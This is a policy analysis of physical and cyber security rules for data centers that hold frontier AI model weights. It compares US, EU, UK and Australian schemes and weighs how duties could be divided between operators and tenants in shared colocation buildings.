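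The incentive would be fairly small. A company that buys $1 billion of equipment and pays tax at 21 percent could use bonus depreciation to deduct the whole cost at once, saving $210 million in tax this year. If it instead spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would still save $210 million, but at a discount rate of 8 percent those savings would be worth about $181 million today. The tax break is therefore worth about $29 million, and a company would not spend more than that on security just to get it. A developer that makes no profit would gain even less.

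#### Direct statutes abroad

The European Union already regulates private data centers by statute. Its NIS2 directive covers companies that provide data center services and have at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in yearly turnover. A 2024 regulation lists what they must do, and one chapter covers the building, including its perimeter, entry controls and power supply. National regulators can inspect the largest providers at any time but normally act against medium-sized ones only after signs of a problem. Fines can reach €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover for the largest providers and €7 million or 1.4 percent for medium-sized ones, whichever is higher in each case.

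NIS2 has the same gap as the British threshold for enterprise sites. Its definition of a data center service excludes a company's own data center if no one else uses it. A developer that trained a secret model in such a data center might therefore avoid the rules for data center providers, although it could fall under NIS2 for other services, such as cloud computing.

The EU's critical-entities directive, which deals with protection against sabotage, terrorism and natural disasters, exempts digital infrastructure from its main duties because NIS2 already covers that sector. Member states had until July 2026 to identify the companies the directive covers, which can include data center providers. A provider identified this way gets stricter supervision under NIS2 but avoids the separate duties that a power company would face, unless a member state adds duties of its own.

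Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would require operators to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. Regulators could inspect sites and, for the most serious failures, could fine operators up to £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bill concerns the security of networks and computer systems, so it covers locks and guards only as far as they protect those systems.

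| Scheme | Status | Private AI data centers it reaches | Does it demand physical security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | In force | Sites behind cloud services that agencies buy at this level | Yes |
| CMMC Level 3 | Phasing in until 2028 | Sites that hold especially sensitive defense information | Only through Level 2 |
| Section 1513 | Law, with no deadline for the requirements | Sites of the Defense Department's AI suppliers and hosts | Yes, once the requirements exist |
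| AI diffusion rule | Unenforced since May 2025 | Foreign sites that wanted American chips | Yes |
| Federal Data Center Enhancement Act | Expired October 1, 2026 | Sites that contractors ran for agencies | Yes |
| British bill | Before Parliament in October 2026 | Sites above its power thresholds | Yes, to protect the systems |
| NIS2 | EU law, applied through national laws | Medium and large providers, but not purely in-house sites | Yes |
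| Critical-entities directive | EU law, applied through national laws | Those a member state lists | Not from data centers |
| Australia's framework | Introduced in 2021 | Hosts of sensitive government data | Partly; ownership matters more |

The European and British rules cover the largest number of private sites, but they were written mainly to prevent service interruptions. An inspector could find a site fully compliant even if a foreign intelligence agency could copy the model weights stored there. The American schemes address espionage more directly but apply to far fewer buildings.

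### Why American policy remains voluntary

The Trump administration has chosen to cooperate with AI companies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up voluntary government testing. The president signed it on June 2, 2026, after the White House postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" by testing their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

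The order rules out using this testing program as a basis for mandatory licenses or approvals for new models, but it does not mention the data centers that host them. The government still has other powers, and ten days later Commerce used export law to restrict who could use two of Anthropic's models.

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary.

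Outside auditing is the part of the accord closest to certification, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Until they agree on standards, one company's auditor might interview managers while another's tests security by trying to steal a model, and both could report that the controls work. The companies' promises also concern how models behave, including whether they hack other systems, and don't bind landlords that rent space to them.

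In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that at the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Cooperation can be faster than regulation, as the companies signed a one-page document in a day, while the Defense Department has no date for its AI security rules. Companies may also tell a partner about weaknesses that they would hide from an agency able to fine them. But a company can stop cooperating when security starts to threaten its lead over its rivals, which is when the public most needs the protection.

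The administration may still change its approach. On October 4, it announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the group will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about February 1, 2027.

#### Senator Warner's S.5061

S.5061 would make voluntary testing mandatory. A provider would have to give the NSA its frontier model, including the weights, at least 21 days before release and enter the model in a public registry. The government could not block the release, and the provider could ignore any advice it received. King & Spalding calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime.

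The bill sets no security standard for buildings. A new board would recommend cybersecurity measures and ways to assess the risk from employees, but companies could ignore both. The bill also sets up a pilot program in which the NSA shares intelligence with AI companies that serve federal agencies. Under the U.S. Senate text, participation does not count as a certification, and the sharing arrangements may not set standards or requirements for AI development.

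The bill sets a penalty of at least $100,000 for each day the model stays on the market, with no maximum. For a model that earns $10 million a day, the minimum would be 1 percent of sales. Before suing, the attorney general would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and hand it to the NSA. A company could therefore release an untested model, comply after receiving notice, and pay nothing. By then, someone might already have used the model for the attacks that testing was supposed to prevent.

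The testing would also create another copy of the weights at the NSA. The NSA is probably better than most companies at stopping foreign spies, but Edward Snowden's case shows that insiders can steal from it.

The best argument for a statute is that it would hold every American rival to the same three-week testing period. In an August 2026 letter, several senators also argued that a clear public framework would give companies and allies confidence in American AI (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The bill had no cosponsors when AIP listed it in *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), and King & Spalding expects neither of Warner's bills to pass in its current form before this Congress ends in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then has to be reintroduced.

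#### Bills about electricity

Most of Congress's data center bills concern electricity and water. *House Passes Bill to Curb Data Center Energy Costs* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) describes the most popular one, H.R. 9340, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would help states protect other customers from data centers' power costs. *Federal data center rules expire in September*, from Straight Arrow News, cites a Gallup poll in which more than 70 percent of Americans opposed data centers in their communities, mainly because of energy and water use. Nobody outside a company would notice if its model weights were stolen, whereas voters see their electricity bills every month.

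Other bills deal with security without regulating buildings. According to Executive Gov, a bipartisan Senate bill would have the NSA write a playbook on protecting AI from theft and sabotage, but companies would not have to follow it. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that, because of the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing AI models.

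#### A self-regulatory body

Leading AI companies have proposed a body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American securities brokers. King & Spalding cites reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the industry. Members' fees could pay for specialists whom a government agency would struggle to hire, and the body could revise technical standards without waiting for Congress.

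However, FINRA's power comes from federal law, which requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. An AI body without that legal backing could expel a member that failed an inspection, but the member could keep running its data centers.

The electricity industry offers a closer precedent because its rules cover physical security. A private body, NERC, writes reliability standards for the North American power grid, and a federal regulator makes them binding in the United States. After gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a California substation in April 2013, the regulator ordered a physical security standard and approved NERC's version 19 months after the attack. Owners of the most important substations must have an outside reviewer check their assessment and security plan. NERC can also impose penalties,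 and in 2019 one power company agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of NERC's security standards.

The largest members could write rules that suit themselves. Frontier developers might favor a standard that puts most of the work on landlords, or one that small rivals can't afford. An AI body would need seats for both data center operators and tenants, and a government agency would need the power to reject its rules.

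### What inspectors have found

Critics of certification say that it measures paperwork. Audits of existing schemes support part of that complaint, especially where organizations grade themselves.

The most relevant American audit covers the government's own data centers. The Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023 directed the White House budget office (OMB) to set minimum requirements for cybersecurity, resilience and availability. OMB put them into effect with its *Implementation Guidance for the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act* (2025). *Federal Data Centers*, a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), found that none of the 21 agencies with data centers had fully met all the requirements as of August 2026, seven months after the main deadline. Only four agencies fully met the requirement on information and physical security, and the other 17 partly met it.

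GAO relied on documents and interviews, so a partial score could mean a weak fence or just a missing policy. Its comparison of agencies' claims with their documents is more revealing, because nine agencies said they used automated tools to monitor their data centers but their documents did not always show it. The requirements expired on September 30, 2026, before GAO published its findings. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Asks Congress to Revisit Federal Data Center Law*, GAO therefore made no recommendations to the agencies and instead asked Congress to consider renewing or replacing the law.

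Contractors have also overstated their compliance. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes a steady series of Justice Department settlements in 2025 with companies that accepted security terms in defense contracts without complying. One of them, MORSECORP, agreed to pay $4.6 million. It had scored its own compliance at 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. Its consultant later scored it at −142, and the company took almost a year to correct the score it had reported to the government.

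Outside assessors would have caught an error that large, but they need oversight too. In January 2025 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the department had not effectively carried out its process for authorizing CMMC assessors. Assessors also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they examine choose and pay them. An agency could reduce this problem by collecting the fees and assigning the assessors itself.

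Inspectors who visit sites find physical faults that they would miss if they only read documents. From 2007 until Congress let the program expire in July 2023, the federal government enforced security rules at chemical plants where a theft or attack could cause great harm. Toward the end, the program covered about 3,200 plants, and inspectors made about 160 visits a month, enough to reach each plant every 20 months. More than a third of inspections found at least one security gap, even though the owners knew that inspectors would come. The owners could then fix those gaps.

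A system that passes an assessment can still be breached by a capable state. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of senior officials at the State and Commerce departments through Microsoft's cloud service, which had a FedRAMP authorization. A federal review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

Defenses against ordinary criminals have had better results. The British government reports that organizations with the controls in its basic Cyber Essentials scheme make 92 percent fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Careful organizations are more likely to join, so the scheme doesn't account for the whole difference. Still, the figure suggests that certification to a modest standard has some value, and it is more relevant to an SL3 standard for public AI services than to SL5.

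Inspectors assessing a facility for SL5 would have to try to steal weights or disable equipment. The number of inspectors would be manageable. If the United States had 200 covered facilities and a team of eight spent two weeks at each every year, the work would take 400 team-weeks. At 45 working weeks a year, that would require nine teams, or 72 people. Recruiting qualified people would be harder, because AI companies and intelligence agencies want the same specialists.

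The inspectors' reports would also need strong protection, because a list of every weakness at 200 AI data centers would be very useful to a foreign intelligence agency that stole it. The regulator could publish the number of sites that failed and the general kinds of fault, and share the details of each fault only with the company that has to fix it.

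## Enforcing the rules in buildings shared by several tenants

An inspector who finds a fault in a colocation building may have more trouble determining who has to fix it than in a company's own data center. The fault may be in a door that the operator manages, a server that a tenant owns, or a cooling pipe that serves everyone. Repairing it can require the agreement of companies that have nothing to do with AI.

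### How much frontier computing is in rented space

Cloud partners own nearly all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and in 2026 it has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the AI cloud firm CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google and had perhaps 1.4 gigawatts, although that estimate comes from a memo its rival OpenAI wrote for investors.

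The cloud firms, in turn, often rent the buildings. DC Byte's *Why the Future of Hyperscale Infrastructure Will Be Hybrid* (2026) finds that ten large cloud and internet companies had about a third of their working capacity in colocation facilities at the end of 2025, nearly double the share eight years earlier. The share was about 12 percent for Meta, 20 percent for Google, 30 percent for Amazon, 40 percent for Microsoft, and close to 100 percent for Oracle and CoreWeave. Colocation makes up 44 percent of the capacity that the ten companies have committed to or started building. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* puts the leased share of hyperscale capacity at just over 40 percent, a little higher than DC Byte's figure for working capacity.

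Neither firm distinguishes buildings leased whole by one company from buildings shared by several. Most of the largest AI sites are leased whole. According to Baxtel's *Crusoe*, Crusoe develops the Abilene campus in Texas, Oracle is reportedly Crusoe's customer, and OpenAI is Oracle's customer. Of the three companies, only OpenAI runs models there.

Shared buildings are more likely among smaller sites. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* reports more than 850 megawatts across 43 data centers, an average of about 20 megawatts each, and claims nine of the ten leading model providers as customers. *Neoclouds*, from the newsletter measuredai, reports that CoreWeave leased essentially all of its sites as of March 2026. A 20-megawatt site could be a whole building or a few halls in a larger one.

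Nobody publishes a count of the frontier models running in shared buildings. Epoch AI tracks data centers through satellite images and public records, but TechSpot quotes its warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it. Probably little frontier training happens in shared buildings, but many of the model copies that serve users may run there.

### A 60-megawatt building with four tenants

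To illustrate how the rules would work, suppose an operator has leased all 60 megawatts of a building's capacity: 30 to a cloud firm, 12 to a bank, 6 to a company that stores medical records and 12 to a frontier developer. The developer has a hall to itself, where about 8,000 of its own accelerators run a closed model for the public. About 600 people hold badges for the building, and 80 of them need to enter the developer's hall.

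Operators generally divide the work the same way. WhiteFiber, which rents out space for AI computing, says the operator is responsible for physical security, power, cooling and the point where outside networks connect. The customer handles logins, encryption and the setup of its own workloads. Auditors expect both sides to sign a shared responsibility matrix, which assigns each duty. CoreSite, another colocation operator, tells customers that renting space in a secure building doesn't relieve them of their own compliance duties.

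Audit reports follow the same split. The usual report for an American operator is a SOC 2, in which an accountant tests the operator's controls. It typically lists what customers must do for those controls to work, such as telling the operator when someone with a badge leaves the company. A cloud firm in rented space can also get its own SOC 2 report that leaves out the landlord's controls and so contains almost nothing about how the building's doors are secured.

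The contracts limit operators' financial stake in what tenants store. Operators commonly compensate tenants for outages with rent credits, and other damages are capped at some number of months' fees. If a developer leases 12 megawatts at $150 per kilowatt per month and the cap is one year's rent, the operator would owe the developer at most $21.6 million in damages for a guard's mistake, less than a third of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

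### Who could carry out each requirement

| Requirement | Who can do it | Whose agreement they need |
|---|---|---|
| Entry control | Operator at the gate and main door, developer at its hall | Other tenants, if the rules at the main door change |
| Staff checks | Each company for its own people | Operator, for its technicians and contractors |
| Shielding | Developer | Operator, and often its lender |
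| Network isolation | Developer in its hall, operator along shared cable routes | Operator and telecom companies |
| Power and cooling controls | Operator | Every tenant on the same equipment |
| Deliveries | Operator at the loading dock, developer after that | Other tenants, if guards search their goods |
| Inspection | Regulator or outside assessor | Operator for common areas, each tenant for its own hall |
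| Incident reports | Whoever notices the incident | Companies whose confidential information the report contains |

The developer can build a vestibule at its own door if the corridor has room, but it can't control who walks past. A ban on phones throughout the building would affect 520 badge holders who never enter the hall. The nearest guards who could respond to an alarm work for the operator. If the developer hasn't vetted them, it must either let them in anyway during an emergency or keep its own guards on duty at all hours.

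Cooling technicians need access even more often. WhiteFiber advises operators of liquid-cooled halls to visually inspect for leaks regularly and keep written procedures for containing them. Under the escort rule in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a technician who discovered a leak at 3 a.m. would have to wait for an escort while coolant ran toward the servers. The developer could vet a small group of the operator's technicians in advance, but the operator would then have to keep them on the contract and schedule them for that hall. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that short-term local contractors often do this kind of routine work.

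Shielding matters more in a shared building because an eavesdropper can get closer. On a private campus, the nearest public land might be 500 meters from the servers, whereas a neighboring tenant could put an antenna 5 meters away. In open air, the signal would be 10,000 times stronger at 5 meters than at 500, so the hall would need about 40 decibels of extra shielding. The developer can install the shielding, but the operator has to approve the extra weight on the floor and every new opening for pipes and cables.

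Telecom cables usually reach tenants through a "meet-me room", where the operator connects them to outside networks. The developer can encrypt everything before it leaves the hall, so that someone who taps a cable learns little, but the developer can't stop someone from cutting the cable or unplugging it in that room. Some operators also run the network for their tenants and use software settings to keep each tenant's traffic separate. WhiteFiber says many AI colocation sites are too lax about recording and approving changes to those settings.

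Deliveries are easier to secure. The developer can send its own staff to meet the truck, check the seals and take the crates straight to its hall, so that new servers never sit overnight on a shared dock. Old drives pose a greater risk, since one sent out for repair may hold the model's weights. The developer should destroy old drives inside the hall and let the operator's guards check that none leave.

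An inspector would have a right to enter only the places the rule covers. If the rule covered only the AI developer's hall, the inspector could test the hall's door but could not enter the pump room or examine the other side of the hall's walls, where another tenant, such as a bank, might keep its servers. The bank might refuse entry because it has promised its customers confidentiality. The rule would therefore have to give the inspector access to shared equipment and a narrow right to examine the walls from the neighbors' side.

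Incident reporting can fail because each company sees only part of an attack. Suppose the operator's cameras record a stranger near the cable room on Monday, and the developer notices strange network traffic on Tuesday. Neither event is alarming by itself. If the stranger had used one of the bank's badges to enter, a confidentiality clause might stop the operator from telling the developer. The law would have to override such clauses for security incidents and specify whose knowledge of an incident starts a 24-hour reporting deadline.

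### Shared equipment and hidden workloads

All four tenants share a grid connection, generators, chilled water and a fire system. The operator controls much of this equipment from one building management system, a network of computers and sensors. Someone who broke into that system could shut the model down even if they never reached its weights.

A hall of 2,000 square meters with a 5-meter ceiling holds about 12 tonnes of air. If cooling stopped and the air absorbed all 12 megawatts of heat, it would warm by about 1 degree Celsius per second. The servers, walls and remaining coolant would slow the warming, but the developer would probably have only minutes to shut down its servers safely.

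A neighbor could also cause damage without breaking in. Guo and Tomlinson include deliberate power and heat attacks among the risks of shared sites. Some operators sell more power than their equipment can deliver at once, because tenants rarely all reach their peak together. Suppose the equipment can supply 54 megawatts and the tenants normally draw 48, including 22 for the cloud firm. If the cloud firm's customers pushed its use to the full 30 megawatts, the total would reach 56 and safety switches could cut the power. An attacker could try this remotely by renting servers from the cloud firm.

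NIST's draft leaves out this equipment, which only the operator can protect. A voluntary American standard, ANSI/TIA-942-C, covers power, cooling, fire protection and physical security, according to TIA's *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards*. Shah and Feldman report that the Commerce Department drafted a restriction on the sale of Chinese equipment for American data centers, but that the administration shelved it in early 2026.

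The operator usually can't use the power meter, badge records or corridor cameras to tell what a tenant is computing. It also wouldn't know if the developer put a second copy of the weights in another hall of the building by renting extra accelerators from the cloud firm on busy days. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody clears an accelerator's memory properly, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data.

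A law could require the developer to tell the operator that its hall contains a covered model. The operator would then know which alarms matter most, but more people would know where to find the model. Telling only a few named security staff would keep most of the benefit.

### How existing schemes treat shared buildings

Secure rooms for intelligence work often occupy part of an ordinary office building. Under ICD 705, the government approves only the room, not the rest of the building. Its technical rules bar utilities that serve other areas from running through the room unless the approving official accepts a safeguard. To judge the risk of eavesdropping, officials also consider the "inspectable space" around the equipment, which is the area where eavesdropping would be impractical or where someone has the legal authority to find and remove a listening device. A tenant has no authority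 to search its neighbor's hall, so in the invented building the inspectable space could end at the wall.

These rules suit offices better than computer halls. An air vent in the wall of a secure room generally needs steel bars if it is larger than 96 square inches, about the size of a sheet of paper. Cooling 12 megawatts with outside air that warms by 12 degrees would take about 830 cubic meters of air per second. Moving that air at 5 meters per second would take 166 square meters of openings, or about 2,700 vents of the largest size allowed without bars. Water carries far more heat than the same volume of air, so removing the same heat with water that warms by 10 degrees would take only one supply pipe about 40 centimeters wide and a return pipe of the same size. A certified hall in a shared building should therefore send its heat out through water, even if air cools the servers inside.

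A company that only rents out space provides no cloud service for FedRAMP to approve. The cloud firm renting the hall must show the assessor that someone meets each physical requirement, and it can point to the landlord's work. FedRAMP's High baseline calls for access control at the room that holds the system as well as at the building's entrance. The tenant therefore answers to the government for the landlord's guards. This arrangement works if the tenant can demand changes, but a company renting 6 of a site's 60 megawatts often can't.

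The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires companies that handle card data to record which of its rules they meet themselves and which they leave to each supplier. Suppliers must provide this information when a customer asks for it. The standard has extra tests for providers whose customers share computer systems, but it exempts providers that only rent out data center space from these tests. The bank in the hypothetical building may already collect door logs and audit reports from the operator under this standard, so the developer could reuse some of them.

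In a shared building, Britain's bill would put its data center duties on the operator, as the company that provides the data center service. A tenant that sells cloud services has separate duties under existing cybersecurity rules. The communications regulator, Ofcom, is due to supervise the operator, while the Information Commissioner supervises the tenant, so one break-in could lead to reports to two regulators. The bill would also require the operator to warn customers likely to be affected by a serious incident.

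Australia has dealt most directly with the problem that data center operators can't see what their tenants store or process. Under its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, a company that runs critical infrastructure must take reasonable steps to tell its data storage or processing provider when that provider handles the company's most important data. A provider that knows it serves such customers can then have its own legal duties, such as managing risks and reporting incidents. Australia's separate certification scheme for government hosting began with data center owners and later added cloud firms, so it can cover both a building's owner and a cloud firm renting space there. AI rules could adopt the same duty to inform, applying it to companies that run a covered model instead of critical infrastructure.

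### Five ways to enforce a rule

The costs below are assumptions chosen to show who would pay under each remedy. They are based on a construction cost of $11 million per megawatt, or $132 million for the developer's hall.

| Remedy | Main cost in the invented building | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on the whole building | $30 million of work, and checks on 520 extra people | The operator can't secure the tenant's servers |
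| Certified hall | $20 million for the hall | Shared power and cooling can still fail |
| Duties split by law | $1 million a year for joint tests, records and advice | Each company may blame the other |
| Ban on shared buildings | A move to another site, and lost rent | It does nothing about a careless landlord elsewhere |
| Encrypted computing with remote proof | $7 million a year in lost computing | Physical attacks on the chips |

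#### Duties on the whole building

The regulator could hold the operator responsible for everything on the site, so that the regulator would have one company to inspect and fine. The developer would also get better protection for the shared doors, power and cooling than it could arrange alone.

Whole-building duties would require the operator to enforce rules on servers it doesn't own and can't log in to. It could write the rules into leases, but it would have little way to check whether tenants followed them. Other tenants, such as a bank, a cloud firm or a medical-records company, would face tighter rules to protect a model that isn't theirs, and the extra checks would cover many people who pose little threat to it. Whole-building duties make sense for gates, guards and cooling, but little sense for model weights.

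#### A certified hall in an ordinary building

The developer could instead build its hall to a standard and have it certified, as the government does with intelligence rooms. If the extra walls, vestibule and alarms added 15 percent to the hall's construction cost, the developer would pay about $20 million for them, and the other tenants would barely be affected. Even the SL5 draft allows ordinary areas in the same facility as protected ones, as long as no network connects them.

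This would protect the weights from theft much better than it would protect the service from sabotage. The certificate would depend on conditions outside the hall, which could change after the inspection. A new tenant next door might let an eavesdropper get closer, and replacement guards might fail to respond to an alarm. The operator should have to report such changes to the certifier. A separate cooling plant would also help protect the service from sabotage, if the site had room for one.

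#### Duties split by law

A statute could give the operator and the developer the duties each can perform. The operator would protect the gate, the shared equipment and the records of who enters. The developer would protect its hall, servers and staff, and would tell the operator about the covered model. This division matches the responsibility matrix that many tenants and operators already sign, but under the statute the regulator could penalize either company for failing in its duties, and neither could contract out of them.

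According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, NIST's draft already treats security in shared sites as a joint responsibility of operators, tenants and model owners, though it gives more guidance for operators. Government contracts could adopt the same balance if later versions of the draft keep it.

The main risk is in tasks that need both the developer and the operator. If an intruder gets in with a former employee's badge, the developer may have failed to report the departure, or the operator may have failed to cancel the badge. The statute should make one company responsible for each shared task and require both to test these tasks together. For example, the developer could report a fictional departure and check an hour later whether the badge still opens the main door.

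#### A ban on shared buildings

A government could keep the most sensitive models out of shared buildings. This would remove hostile neighbors and be easy to check. It would also go much further than the unenforced diffusion rule of January 2025, which required companies to keep weights on servers separate from other companies' data but, as Shah and Feldman describe it, did not require a separate building.

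The developer would have to move its 12 megawatts somewhere else. DC Byte finds that both colocation and self-built projects take about 16.5 months on average from the start of construction to operation. Finding land and a power connection comes first and can take longer. A ban that gave the developer only a year would probably force it to crowd into existing sites or shut down part of its service.

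A ban on shared buildings would also be hard to define. Two buildings with one tenant each may still share a substation, a gate and a team of guards. A developer that leases a whole building still depends on its landlord if the landlord controls the doors and cooling. A ban is much easier to justify for models that a developer keeps for its own research, which it can train and run at a few sites, than for models that have to serve customers everywhere.

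#### Encrypted computing with remote proof

Confidential computing lets a tenant use a machine without trusting everyone who can log in to it. A protected area of the chip holds a secret key, created by the manufacturer or the chip. When the machine starts, it measures the software it is about to run and signs the result with that key. This signed proof is called remote attestation. The developer's key server, at another site, compares the result with a list of approved software and sends the key that unlocks the weights only if they match. The weights stay encrypted on drives and cables, and the chip decrypts them only inside its protected area.

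This is meant to keep out the operator as well as the other tenants. It would also help with what Guo and Tomlinson call a three-way "trust dilemma", in which users want privacy, model owners want to protect their weights and operators want protection from harmful code. A new specification from ETSI, a European standards body, covers accelerator isolation, separate keys for each tenant and decryption tied to particular hardware, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. If encryption slowed the work by 5 percent, the developer would lose the equivalent of 400 accelerators, or about $7 million a year at $2 an hour each.

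In a shared building, an attacker may be able to touch the machine, and chip makers' security claims don't cover that. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory. They extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. With Intel's signing keys, they could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. This also undermined Nvidia accelerators' proofs that they were protected, where those proofs relied on the processor.

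Encryption therefore can't replace the guards and locked doors. It can protect the weights from a remote hacker or a dishonest administrator, and a thief who steals a drive gets only scrambled data, but it can't keep the cooling running.

The most practical choice for the developer's public model is to house it in a certified hall, make the operator legally responsible for the shared doors and equipment, and add encryption as an extra layer. Each measure covers a gap in the others, and none requires the bank to rebuild its own hall.

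### Who would pay and who would lose

Many American commercial leases specify who pays when the law changes. Commonly, the landlord pays to comply with rules that apply to the whole building, and the tenant pays to comply with rules triggered by its own use. Under such a lease, the wording of a rule's threshold could shift millions of dollars in costs between the data center operator, as landlord, and the AI developer, as tenant. The operator would pay most of the cost of a rule covering every building above 1 megawatt, while the developer would pay most of the cost of a rule covering buildings with frontier models.

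Suppose the operator spends $30 million on the whole building and recovers it over ten years, without interest. That is $3 million a year, or 2.8 percent of the building's $108 million in yearly rent. If the developer pays it all, its rent rises by nearly 14 percent. If the tenants split the cost in proportion to power, the medical-records company pays $300,000 a year to help protect the developer's model.

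The medical-records company might also lose its space if the operator decides that one large tenant is easier to certify than four and refuses to renew the smaller leases. Shah and Feldman describe vacancies near zero for a third year, so the company could struggle to find another building. A certified hall would do the least harm here because it lets small tenants stay.

Confidentiality causes a different dispute. Shah and Feldman recommend that companies with frontier models at least find out who their neighbors are, since landlords rarely advertise this. But the bank may have a good reason to keep its location secret, and the developer certainly does. The regulator could collect the full list of tenants and their owners and tell the developer only whether any of them raises a concern.

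Existing leases would slow enforcement. If the bank has eight years left on a lease that allows its contractors to use the main entrance without a search, the operator can't simply start searching them. A statute could override that term, but lawmakers would then face demands for compensation. Applying the rule only when leases begin or renew would avoid most of those disputes but leave some buildings unprotected for years.

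Lenders would also want a say, because loans secured on commercial buildings often require the lender's consent for major construction or changes to important leases. If the operator defaulted, the lender could take over the building and sell it to an owner that the regulator had never vetted. If the developer borrowed money to buy its accelerators, a creditor could also repossess servers whose drives still held the weights. The rule should let the developer wipe or remove its drives before anyone takes the hardware, and it should require any new owner of the building to pass the same checks as the old one.

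Strict rules would also favor companies that own their buildings. The five largest hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta, which lease the least, would have an advantage over Oracle and CoreWeave, which lease nearly everything. OpenAI rents from both Oracle and CoreWeave, so the rules could raise its costs while adding little to those of its competitor Google. The effect would be smaller if the rules covered only shared buildings, since campuses like Abilene have one user, and much larger if officials treated all leased space as risky.

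### What operators and regulators can each argue

Operators can fairly say that they sell space, power and cooling, and that their customers don't want them to know what happens on the servers. Making an operator responsible for a hidden workload would push it to monitor its tenants or refuse AI companies. Operators already pay for audits, and a new AI certificate could repeat much of that work. They can also point out that the case against them rests mainly on possible harms. Shah and Feldman explain how a spy might exploit a shared building but don't document a theft of frontier weights from one.

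Regulators have a good case for regulating the building itself, because neither the tenant nor the operator has both the power and the incentive to remove the risks there. A tenant can't fix the main door, the pump room or the shared generators, however much it spends on its own hall. It also can't easily threaten to leave, because vacancies are so low. The operator could fix these shared parts but has limited reason to, because its contract caps the damages.

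The operators are persuasive about servers and the regulators about doors and cooling, which favors splitting the duties by law and limiting the operator's share to what it can see and control. Shared power and cooling would be the hardest to negotiate, because making equipment safer for one tenant may require the operator to shut it down for all four.
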